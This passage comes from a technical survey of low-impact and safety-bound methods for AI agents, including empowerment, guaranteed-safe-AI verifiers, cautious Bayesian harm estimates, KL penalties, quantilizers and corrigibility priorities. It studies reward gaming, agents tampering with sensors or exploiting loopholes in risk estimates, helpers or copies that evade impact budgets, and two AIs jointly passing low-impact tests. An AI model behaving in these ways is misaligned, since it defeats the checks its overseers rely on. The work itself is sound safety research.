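| Two switches for one lamp | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Toy car only | 1.39 | 0 | 4 |

With only the toy car, the agent can't influence where the car goes, so the agent's empowerment is 0. A count of reachable states includes all four corners, even though the agent can't choose between them. Neither measure distinguishes the fire from any other outcome.

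*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) compares a state in which 100 actions all have the same effect with one in which the hundredth has a different effect. Empowerment is 0 bits in the first state and 1 bit in the second, because the agent could choose the hundredth action half the time. If the agent chose uniformly, the mutual information between action and outcome in the second state would be only about 0.08 bits, so a measure based on uniform choice would barely change. The disordering recursion gives $\log 100$ in both states.

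The usual multi-step version of empowerment depends only on the final state. Suppose a robot must press three lamp switches, once each, in any order. All six orders end with the same three lamps lit, so its empowerment over three steps is 0. The disordering potential is $\log 6$, because the lamps can come on in six different sequences. A designer who cares only about the final state might prefer empowerment, but it would also be unaffected by an hour-long power cut that ended before the final state.

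*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that covers the whole trajectory and lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. This version would give the lamps $\log_2 6$, about 2.6 bits. The paper measures a person's influence, and it uses the maximising policy only to score a state, not to predict what the person will do. A safety bound uses its worst-case policy in the same way.

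Empowerment takes more computation than the disordering recursion. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, then the only method in use, which repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action and estimates the result by sampling. The paper calls this too slow for a robot in operation and proposes a faster method. The disordering recursion needs only a log-sum for each state because it counts the choice of action.

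A designer could cap the agent's empowerment or try to raise people's, but raising people's empowerment does not cap the agent's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which continues Heitzig and Potham's work, lists effects of its objective that include a possible increase in the inequality in power between AI systems and individual people, as well as manipulation of human beliefs.

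All these measures need a description of the state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers this impractical for existential risks in open-ended environments and proposes limiting the length of action sequences instead. It argues that developers can identify and exclude individually harmful actions, and that combining a few harmless ones adds little risk, but that nobody can be sure the same is true of thousands or millions of optimised steps. The limit is easy to check, but it depends heavily on what counts as one action, since a single command can start a program that runs for a month.

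### A bound on the probability of catastrophe

Someone has to specify that fires are bad to separate the fire from the toy car. The bounds that follow rely on a specification of catastrophe or harm. They usually check one proposed plan instead of everything the agent could do, so the worst case is a maximum over models of the world that might be true.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer, proposes scoring such plans on a scale bounded at both ends, or by a yes or no to whether a catastrophe occurred. A search can then find a plan that achieves the maximum score. He also proposes that the score cover the whole trajectory, including the actions, because a score that covered only the final state would make any means of reaching that state acceptable.

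Even a yes-or-no outcome leaves an incentive to seek power, because in an uncertain world an agent can always make success slightly more likely by gaining more control. Dalrymple would therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. A plan with a 99.9% chance of success would then score no better than one with 98%, so the agent would gain nothing by taking over the power grid to raise its chances further. With a shutdown timer, the agent would also benefit from gaining power only if it could use that power quickly.

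The easiest plan might still involve too much power, so Dalrymple adds a penalty for departing from the trajectory the world would follow if no powerful AI acted. He recognises the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2012, that an agent can lower this penalty by controlling irrelevant events so that they go as forecast. To address it, he leaves human behaviour largely open in the model, allowing many ways people might act, assigning no probabilities to them, and judging a plan by the worst case. Dalrymple expects that leaving people alone will then be the best way to limit the largest possible divergence.

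A commenter asked how to define divergence, given that any useful plan has butterfly effects, and how uncertainty about people would stop the AI from interfering while still letting it do its job. The replies don't settle either question. The remedy is promising for people's choices, but it does less to address weather, machines or markets, where the agent may have a good forecast and an easy way to make it come true.

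Another commenter doubted that anyone could check a model of realistic size. Dalrymple replied that a coarser model can still give a valid bound. Suppose that, in one group of similar states, the chance of an accident at each step lies between 1% and 3%, depending on details the coarse model leaves out. Assuming 3% throughout gives a bound of 26% over ten steps, while the true figure might be under 10%. If the limit were 20%, the plan would fail the check even if it was safe. Dalrymple accepts this kind of error because a rejected plan never leaves the system testing it.

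Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this approach into a general design. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They require a bounded specification because an agent that can satisfy it completely has no reason to do more.

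The guarantee covers the model, and the real world may differ. In their example, the verifier has proved a plan safe for $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. The plan then satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error of one in a thousand per step, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Reaching 98% over 1,000 steps would require an error of about one in 50,000. The formula also assumes that someone knows $\epsilon$, even for new situations that the AI creates.

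Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier's model has to be accurate about every way of causing harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one.

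### When nobody knows which model is true

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of candidate world models, or theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for a proposed action. The system weights each theory by its initial plausibility and by how well it explains the data. If a theory with little weight is true, averaging the forecasts could hide the harm it predicts, so the researchers look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

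An invented example with three theories shows how much this matters.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is about 0.017. The cautious method ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the method keeps A and B and gives 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.009$, it keeps all three and gives 0.60.

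The main theorem says how small $\alpha$ has to be. If $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory and

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true chance of harm stays below the cautious estimate at every step. For 90% confidence and a prior weight of 0.1, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.01, so the bound is 0.60. Using 0.05 would require a true theory that started with more than half of all the weight. A simpler bound in the same paper takes the largest product of weight and harm and divides it by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. Here that gives 1.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

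The theorem doesn't require independent observations, which suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, but it assumes that the true theory is in the set with a prior weight above zero. The designer has to guess that weight to choose $\alpha$, because nobody knows which theory is true. For independent observations from a fixed source, the researchers prove that one cautious theory is enough after some finite amount of data, but they don't show how much.

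An experiment tested the bounds on a simulated choice between ten actions with unknown rewards. An episode lasted up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended it. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high. Each setting of $\alpha$ was run for 10,000 episodes. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

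Two results should worry a designer. At large values of $\alpha$, the method usually overestimated harm across all actions but underestimated it for actions that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk at each step, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A designer who limits the risk of each action therefore also needs to limit the total risk over the episode.

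The data may also fail to distinguish "harm occurred" from "the sensor recorded harm". The two theories make the same predictions until someone tampers with the sensor, and afterwards the data favour the wrong one. With a small enough $\alpha$, the method very probably keeps both theories until the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts it as harm. Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including an agent that learns to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

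### Where the work stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme around Dalrymple's approach and now lists him as a technical adviser. Ammann, who directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the 2024 original aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. But ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it has cancelled, as part of a "strategic pivot", the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning work. That part was meant to support a general-purpose workflow for such systems.

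Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has published a safety case for a "Scientist AI" that only estimates the probability of events. Its training is supposed to give it no incentive to use its predictions to influence events, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. This addresses the danger, left open by the 2024 theorem, that the system estimating risk has aims of its own. But a predictor without such aims can still be wrong, and the agent it checks may still be dangerous.

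Learned models that a verifier can analyse remain largely a research goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, and cites earlier methods for measuring the error the abstraction introduces. Those measurements could supply the $\epsilon$ for the guarantee, at least where the agent has data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model might also predict ordinary days in the building almost perfectly but be wrong about what the button does.

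## Limiting departure from a trusted way of acting

Most of the measures so far need a model of how actions change the world. A designer without a good model can instead limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, which is easier to observe. A default policy is a trusted way of acting, often learned from records of what people did. If people carrying boxes rarely break vases, an agent that acts much as they do should rarely break them either, without the designer having to define a vase.

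However, behaviour is only a stand-in for its effects. One unusual keystroke can erase a database, while an unusual greeting changes nothing that matters.

### Measuring the departure

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, with default policy $\pi_0$ and agent's policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

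Suppose people take the short route, which breaks the vase, 1% of the time and the long route 99% of the time. For an agent that takes each route half the time, the divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.956 - 0.342 = 1.614.$$

The divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural. An agent that always takes the short route has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If people never took the short route, an agent with any chance of taking it would have an infinite divergence. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the first example gives 0.64 nats.

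The formula does not take consequences into account. If database administrators delete a table by mistake in 1 of 1,000 sessions and an agent does so in 1 of 100, the divergence is 0.014 nats. If the administrators begin half their reports with "Hi" and half with "Hello", an agent that always writes "Hello" has a divergence of 0.69 nats. The difference in greetings therefore counts as a departure about fifty times as large as the tenfold increase in mistaken deletions.

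The measure also exaggerates harmless differences when the default policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose a robot arm reaches 10 mm further than people do on average, with the same spread in its movements. The divergence is 0.5 nats if that spread is 10 mm, but 50 nats if it is 1 mm. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes how this happens in practice when a model of expert behaviour becomes far too certain in situations the experts never demonstrated.

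As a penalty, the divergence takes the place of $d$, so the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. A calculation like the one for disordering potential gives the best policy:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}$$

With rewards of 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one, the agent takes the short route 7% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 99.6% of the time at $\lambda = 0.2$. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret maximising reward with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating, with the default policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also show that without the penalty, maximising reward collapses a language model's varied output into a degenerate distribution.

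### The penalty in language-model training

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The default policy is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for research on catalytic materials, estimates the divergence from each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by averaging over its $T$ tokens:

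$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The loss is the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus $\lambda$ times this estimate. If the new model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5 where the old one gave 0.4, the estimate is 0.22 nats per token, or 22 nats for the whole answer.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all cutting-edge language models were then trained with a KL penalty. Recipes published in 2026 differ on whether to keep it. The recipes below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

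*ReviewGuard* (2026), a system to assist peer review, keeps the penalty with a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. CatalyticMLLM keeps it to stop the model's language and formatting from degrading and to prevent "exploitative outputs". *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also includes a fixed reference policy. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty and the reference model because two models did not fit in the memory of its two H100 processors. It still clips each update, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move.

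*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports keeping a KL term, reporting that GRPO without one collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, with error rising during training. But the term in that experiment compared the model with a recent snapshot of itself, so it too limited how fast the model changed rather than how far it moved from a trusted policy. None of these 2026 recipes comes from a large AI laboratory, so they are weak evidence of what such laboratories do. The reasons given for keeping the term concern stable training and exploited rewards, not side effects.

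### Drawing from the best default actions

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, called a quantilizer. It ranks the default actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the default policy and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions had a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It gives the discarded actions a probability of 0, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Therefore, for every action,

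$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the default policy. With $q = 0.01$, an accident with a default probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The bound holds without the designer specifying $c$, so it covers side effects that nobody listed. It is tight when harmful plans rank highly. If 1 of 1,000 equally likely plans breaks the vase, and this saves enough time to rank the plan among the best ten, the quantilizer chooses it 1 time in 10. A maximiser would choose it every time if it ranked first.

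A KL limit is much weaker against rare accidents. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the best 1% has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the default policy. But another policy with the same divergence could cause the one-in-a-million accident about 38% of the time, because KL limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio rather than the ratio itself.

The bound also covers the helper that circumvented attainable utility preservation. If people would almost never build one, the quantilizer rarely will, however useful it would be. MIRI similarly argues that an agent that only has to do well enough might delegate its task to a maximiser, but a quantilizer will avoid this if delegation would be bizarre under the default policy.

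The guarantee still depends on how good the default actions are. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides what the designer wants into the stated reward and an unstated part. If the unstated part can only subtract from the total, and subtracts at most $k$ on average under the demonstrations, then it subtracts at most $k/q$ on average under the quantilizer. If the unstated part can add or subtract without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

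Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately poor stated rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments therefore support staying close to demonstrations more than selecting the best of them.

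### Repeating the choice

The factor $1/q$ applies to one choice. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of $n$ steps can make a particular sequence of actions $(1/q)^n$ times as likely. Suppose three commands together wipe a server, and an administrator would issue each with 1% probability, independently. The administrator would then issue all three with a probability of one in a million. If each command ranks highest at its step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ issues all three every time.

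If harm adds up over independent steps, as when glasses break one at a time, the expected total still rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. But an agent that writes one letter at a time can choose letters that are each ordinary but together spell a command to delete everything.

Quantilizing once over complete plans keeps the original bound but leaves little room for improvement at each step. Over 100 steps, a total factor of 100 is equivalent to $q = 0.955$ per step, so the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions each time. MIRI's summary lists repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers, along with situations in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

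### Limiting the states the agent visits

Small departures can also add up even when the agent takes no rare actions. If a trusted robot steps left or right with equal probability and an agent steps right 51% of the time, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats per step. After 100,000 steps, the trusted robot is typically a few hundred squares from where it started, but the agent is about 2,000 squares to the right.

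*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same effect in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The stated reward included the cost of insulin, so an agent learned to give slightly less insulin than the default policy in each situation. Its choices stayed close to the default, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

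$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_0$ belongs to the default policy. This penalises large ratios much more heavily. In the single-choice example, the quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99, while the policy with the same KL and a 38% chance of an accident has one of about 145,000.

The agent then maximises its average stated reward minus

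$$\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stated reward under the default policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the stated and true rewards under that policy. At a correlation of 0.9 the weight is $0.44\sigma$, and at 0.5 it is $0.87\sigma$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in stated reward over the default policy exceeds the penalty, the true reward has also improved. The theorem applies only to policies whose states and actions sometimes occur under the default policy. A designer also has to estimate $r$ without knowing the true reward.

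Besides the diabetes simulator, the experiments included traffic control, pandemic lockdown policy and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. When the stated reward was average speed, self-driving cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which let the traffic already on it move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

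| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Stated reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limiting actions prevented disaster in all four environments but barely improved on the default policy in the pandemic and made the glucose result slightly worse. Limiting visited states and actions did better in each. However, a chi-squared limit on states alone scored −2.18 on traffic, worse than the limit on actions. The researchers chose the best weights using the true reward, which a designer couldn't do.

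A fifth experiment used a chatbot, and the two kinds of limit were identical because each reply was a single action with nothing after it. They differ when an agent runs commands and acts on the results, which is also when side effects are most likely.

Occupancy measures are harder to work with. The ratio of two action probabilities is easy to calculate, but to estimate the ratio of visits, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the states visited by each policy. The penalty again depends partly on how the world is described, because it can't include differences that the network's inputs leave out.

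### When the trusted policy is itself a model

Designers rarely know how likely trusted people are to take each action, so they train a model to predict those people and measure departures from the model. This substitution affects both quantilizers and KL penalties. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that when a quantilizer uses a generative model, its guarantee relative to normal human actions may not hold.

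Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is unreliable for the same reason. Suppose people never break the vase, but the model, trained on limited data, gives it a 1% chance. An agent that breaks the vase 1% of the time matches the model perfectly, so its divergence from the model is 0. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.01, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

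Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. For every hypothesis about people, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, and from then on maximises the agent's reward.
2. Both hypotheses fit the past equally well, so no amount of past data can separate them. The second loses weight only because its program is longer.
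3. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the predictor still gives the second kind of hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the first.
4. After the event, the agent can switch to maximising reward for a one-off cost of about 14 nats, however safely the people behaved.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty for the switch extremely slowly.

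They looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the default policy. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent used almost none of the KL budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

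A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per token gives little assurance that the agent will act like the original model.

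The experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to make a lasting change in behaviour that few people would make. Silence is not a catastrophe, however, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm the theorem. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

The quantilizer's bound is a partial answer. Applied to whole conversations with $q = 0.01$, it would ensure that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the model occurred in at most 1 in 220 conversations. But if the model assigned a 1% probability to something people would never do, the quantilizer could do it every time.

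Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the model. The new model keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted people, selected by the same rule as in the cautious harm estimate in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of breaking the vase at 1%, 0.1% and 0, the model uses 0, and no finite KL budget allows the agent to break it. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, a limit measured from this model is at least as strict as one measured from the people themselves.

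The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent must ask for help. In theory it asks less and less often as it learns, but nobody yet has a practical way to train such a model. Asking also helps little if the agent is already driving at speed when the hypotheses disagree.

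## Penalties, constraints and budgets, and how their weight is set

Every measure described so far gives a number, and the designer must decide how it affects the agent's choice. The designer can subtract it from the reward, cap it for each plan, cap its total over many plans, or rank it above the reward. These options can lead to very different behaviour, even with the same measure.

### The window for a weight

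Suppose delivering the box adds 0.5 to the measured change and breaking the vase adds another 0.5. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the short route scores $10-\lambda$, the long route scores $8-0.5\lambda$ and doing nothing scores 0. The long route beats the short one when $\lambda$ is above 4 and beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below 16.

When the box and the vase counted as one unit each, the same window ran from 2 to 8. Lindner and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ has to convert units of change into units of reward, so a weight that worked for one robot is little guide to the right weight for the next. They also cite a looser interpretation by Turner and colleagues, that $\lambda$ expresses how wrong the designer expects the stated reward to be.

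More generally, let delivery add $c$ to the measure and the accident add $a$. The window is

$$\frac{2}{a} < \lambda < \frac{8}{c},$$

where 2 is what the shortcut gains and 8 is what a careful delivery is worth. No weight satisfies both conditions unless $c$ is less than $4a$. The task can therefore need somewhat more change than the accident causes, but not four times as much. If delivery adds 0.9 and the vase 0.1, the weight would have to be above 20 and below about 8.9. The robot then breaks the vase at every weight below 10 and stands still at every weight above it. A more tempting shortcut closes the window sooner. If the short route earned 16 points, the window would close as soon as delivery caused as much change as the accident.

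One remedy is to stop counting the change the designer asked for. If only the vase counts, at 0.5, any weight above 4 works, but the penalty would not limit what the robot did to the box. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly leave the contents of an AI's message out of the comparison, and they warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

Even a weight inside the window works only if the task reward is bounded, as it is in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. At $\lambda = 5$ the long route scores 5.5, but a plan that earned 100 points and caused 15 units of change would score 25. Armstrong and Levinstein want a bound the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. If no plan can earn more than 10 points, a plan that causes more than 0.9 units of change can't outscore the long route at $\lambda = 5$.

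### Searching for the right weight

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a designer can safely find a weight by starting so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. The designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might jump over the safe range into the dangerous one. A designer who lowered the box robot's weight from 100 in steps of 20 would see the robot stand still at 20 and break the vase at 0. Halving the weight each time would reach 12.5, which is in the safe range, but only because the top of that range is four times the bottom, a ratio the designer doesn't know in advance.

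Naiff and Goel add that the safe range may be unstable, and that people may not notice leaving it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. There may also be no safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that people report and discuss the mere fact that the AI acted, and that this changes AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict those effects, it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

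A bad measure can also leave the designer without a usable weight. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty on the mass of waste. The reaction that yields the most product per kilogram of waste may produce mostly toxic waste, while another reaction's waste is harmless. A high penalty weight makes the AI shut the plant down, and a lower one risks a toxic release.

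### A limit on each plan

Under a hard constraint, the agent maximises reward only among plans whose measured change is at most $B$. In the original example, any limit of at least 0.5 but less than 1 makes the robot take the long route. The limit does not have to be converted into reward, and a plan that exceeds it is ruled out however high its reward.

A constraint can also select a plan that no penalty weight would. If delivery adds 0.9 to the measured impact and breaking the vase adds 0.1, a limit of 0.9 still selects the long route. Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing the efficient frontier from finance, so that the agent would avoid any plan when another offers more value for the same impact. The long route is on that frontier because neither of the other plans offers as much value with as little impact, but a weighted sum never selects it.

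This suggests raising the allowance from zero in steps instead of lowering a weight. With the original impact values and steps of 0.1, the robot does nothing until the allowance reaches 0.5, then makes a careful delivery. A step could skip the careful route only if it were larger than the 0.5 that breaking the vase adds. The designer therefore needs steps smaller than the impact of the smallest accident that matters, but doesn't need to know how much reward is at stake.

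The method relies on the careful plan causing the least measured change. If the toxic reaction in the chemical plant produces less waste by mass than the careful plan, it will fit within the allowance first. The designer also has to be able to tell whether the first successful plan is safe, so Naiff and Goel's worry about delayed effects applies here too. A simulator would help with both problems if it models the harm.

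Unlike a penalty, a constraint does nothing to discourage changes that stay below the limit. If the limit is 0.7, and scratching the floor would add 0.2 to the measure and raise the robot's score by 0.1 points, a constrained robot will scratch the floor as long as its total stays below 0.7. A robot with a penalty of weight 5 wouldn't, because it would lose a full point for the scratch. A designer can use both, with a penalty to discourage small changes and a limit to stop large ones.

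### A weight that adjusts itself

The designer can also choose the limit and let an algorithm find the weight. Lindner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which maximising reward minus penalty has the same solution as maximising reward under a constraint. A common method adjusts it after every run:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - B)\right)$$

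Here $d$ is the change in that run and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it.

With the original costs, a limit of 0.5, a step size of 1 and a starting weight of 0, the robot breaks a vase in each of the first eight runs, and each run raises the weight by 0.5. At $\lambda = 4$ the two routes tie. If the robot settles ties by choosing the route with the smaller change, it takes the long route from then on, and the weight stays at 4 because that route's change equals the limit.

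With a slightly looser limit of 0.6, the weight falls by 0.1 after every careful run, so the robot soon breaks another vase. Over time, it breaks a vase in one of every five runs. The rule therefore holds the average change to 0.6, but each run with a broken vase exceeds the limit.

The difference is larger when delivery adds 0.9 and the vase 0.1. With a limit of 0.9, the weight settles near 10, and the robot takes the short route nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing. It earns 9 points on average, while the long route would earn 8. A limit on each run would save every vase. An average limit suits damage that builds up gradually, such as wear on a floor, much better than it suits accidents.

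### Budgets and copies

A limit on each plan doesn't stop small changes from adding up, since a thousand deliveries at 0.5 each cause 500 units of change. A total budget limits the sum over a period. Suppose the robot has a budget of 5 for the week. If there are always more boxes to deliver, it does best by taking the long route ten times, because that earns more reward per unit of change. But a budget larger than the careful deliveries need encourages breakage. If there are only seven boxes, delivering them all carefully uses 3.5 and leaves 1.5. The short route earns 2 extra points for 0.5 more change, so the robot takes it for three of the boxes and breaks three vases.

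The budget also fails when many copies of the agent each have their own budget. If each of 200 robots may break one glass, together they can break all 200 glasses in the storeroom without any robot exceeding its budget. Dividing one budget among the copies would fix this if the number of copies were known and fixed, but a software agent may be able to start more.

Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem with their approach. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output, which they call a patch rather than a principled solution. Indifference removes an AI's reason to plan around the others' contributions, but their separate effects can still add up.

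Armstrong and Levinstein use the same kind of indifference to produce a large effect on purpose. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate and cares only about worlds in which a second AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses because people lack the vertical coordinate, so Alice's answer has a low impact. Bob calculates the vertical coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Alice is off. Both are actually on, so the laser hits and deflects the asteroid, even though each AI passes a test for low impact. The scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because their behaviour becomes undefined once they notice that their assumption is false.

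A shared budget would have to measure changes in the world rather than in each agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel note that a measure over features of the world counts a change whether the agent or a helper caused it. Every copy's changes would then count toward the same total. The baseline would have to be a world without any of the copies, because comparing one robot's action with a no-op in a building full of other robots leaves out the damage the others do. The copies would also need a way to share the budget fairly, because the first to act could use it all.

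### A strict order of priorities

A designer may want assurance that no amount of task reward can outweigh the limit on impact. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes a strict ranking of five scores for an agent meant to stay corrigible, or open to correction and shutdown. From highest to lowest priority, the scores reward the agent for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task.

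The low-impact score adapts AUP to an agent that can't see the whole state. There are $k$ auxiliary scores, each between 0 and 1. Let $m_i$ be the average of score $i$ over the states the agent thinks possible before it acts, weighted by their probabilities, and let $m_i'$ be the same average afterwards. The impact is

$$\frac{|m_1 - m_1'| + \dots + |m_k - m_k'|}{k}.$$

This one-step version assumes that doing nothing leaves the world as it is, which would not hold on the conveyor belt.

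Nayebi builds the order out of an ordinary weighted sum with large gaps between the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Suppose the task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the smallest impact the measure can register is $c$. Low impact takes priority over the task if

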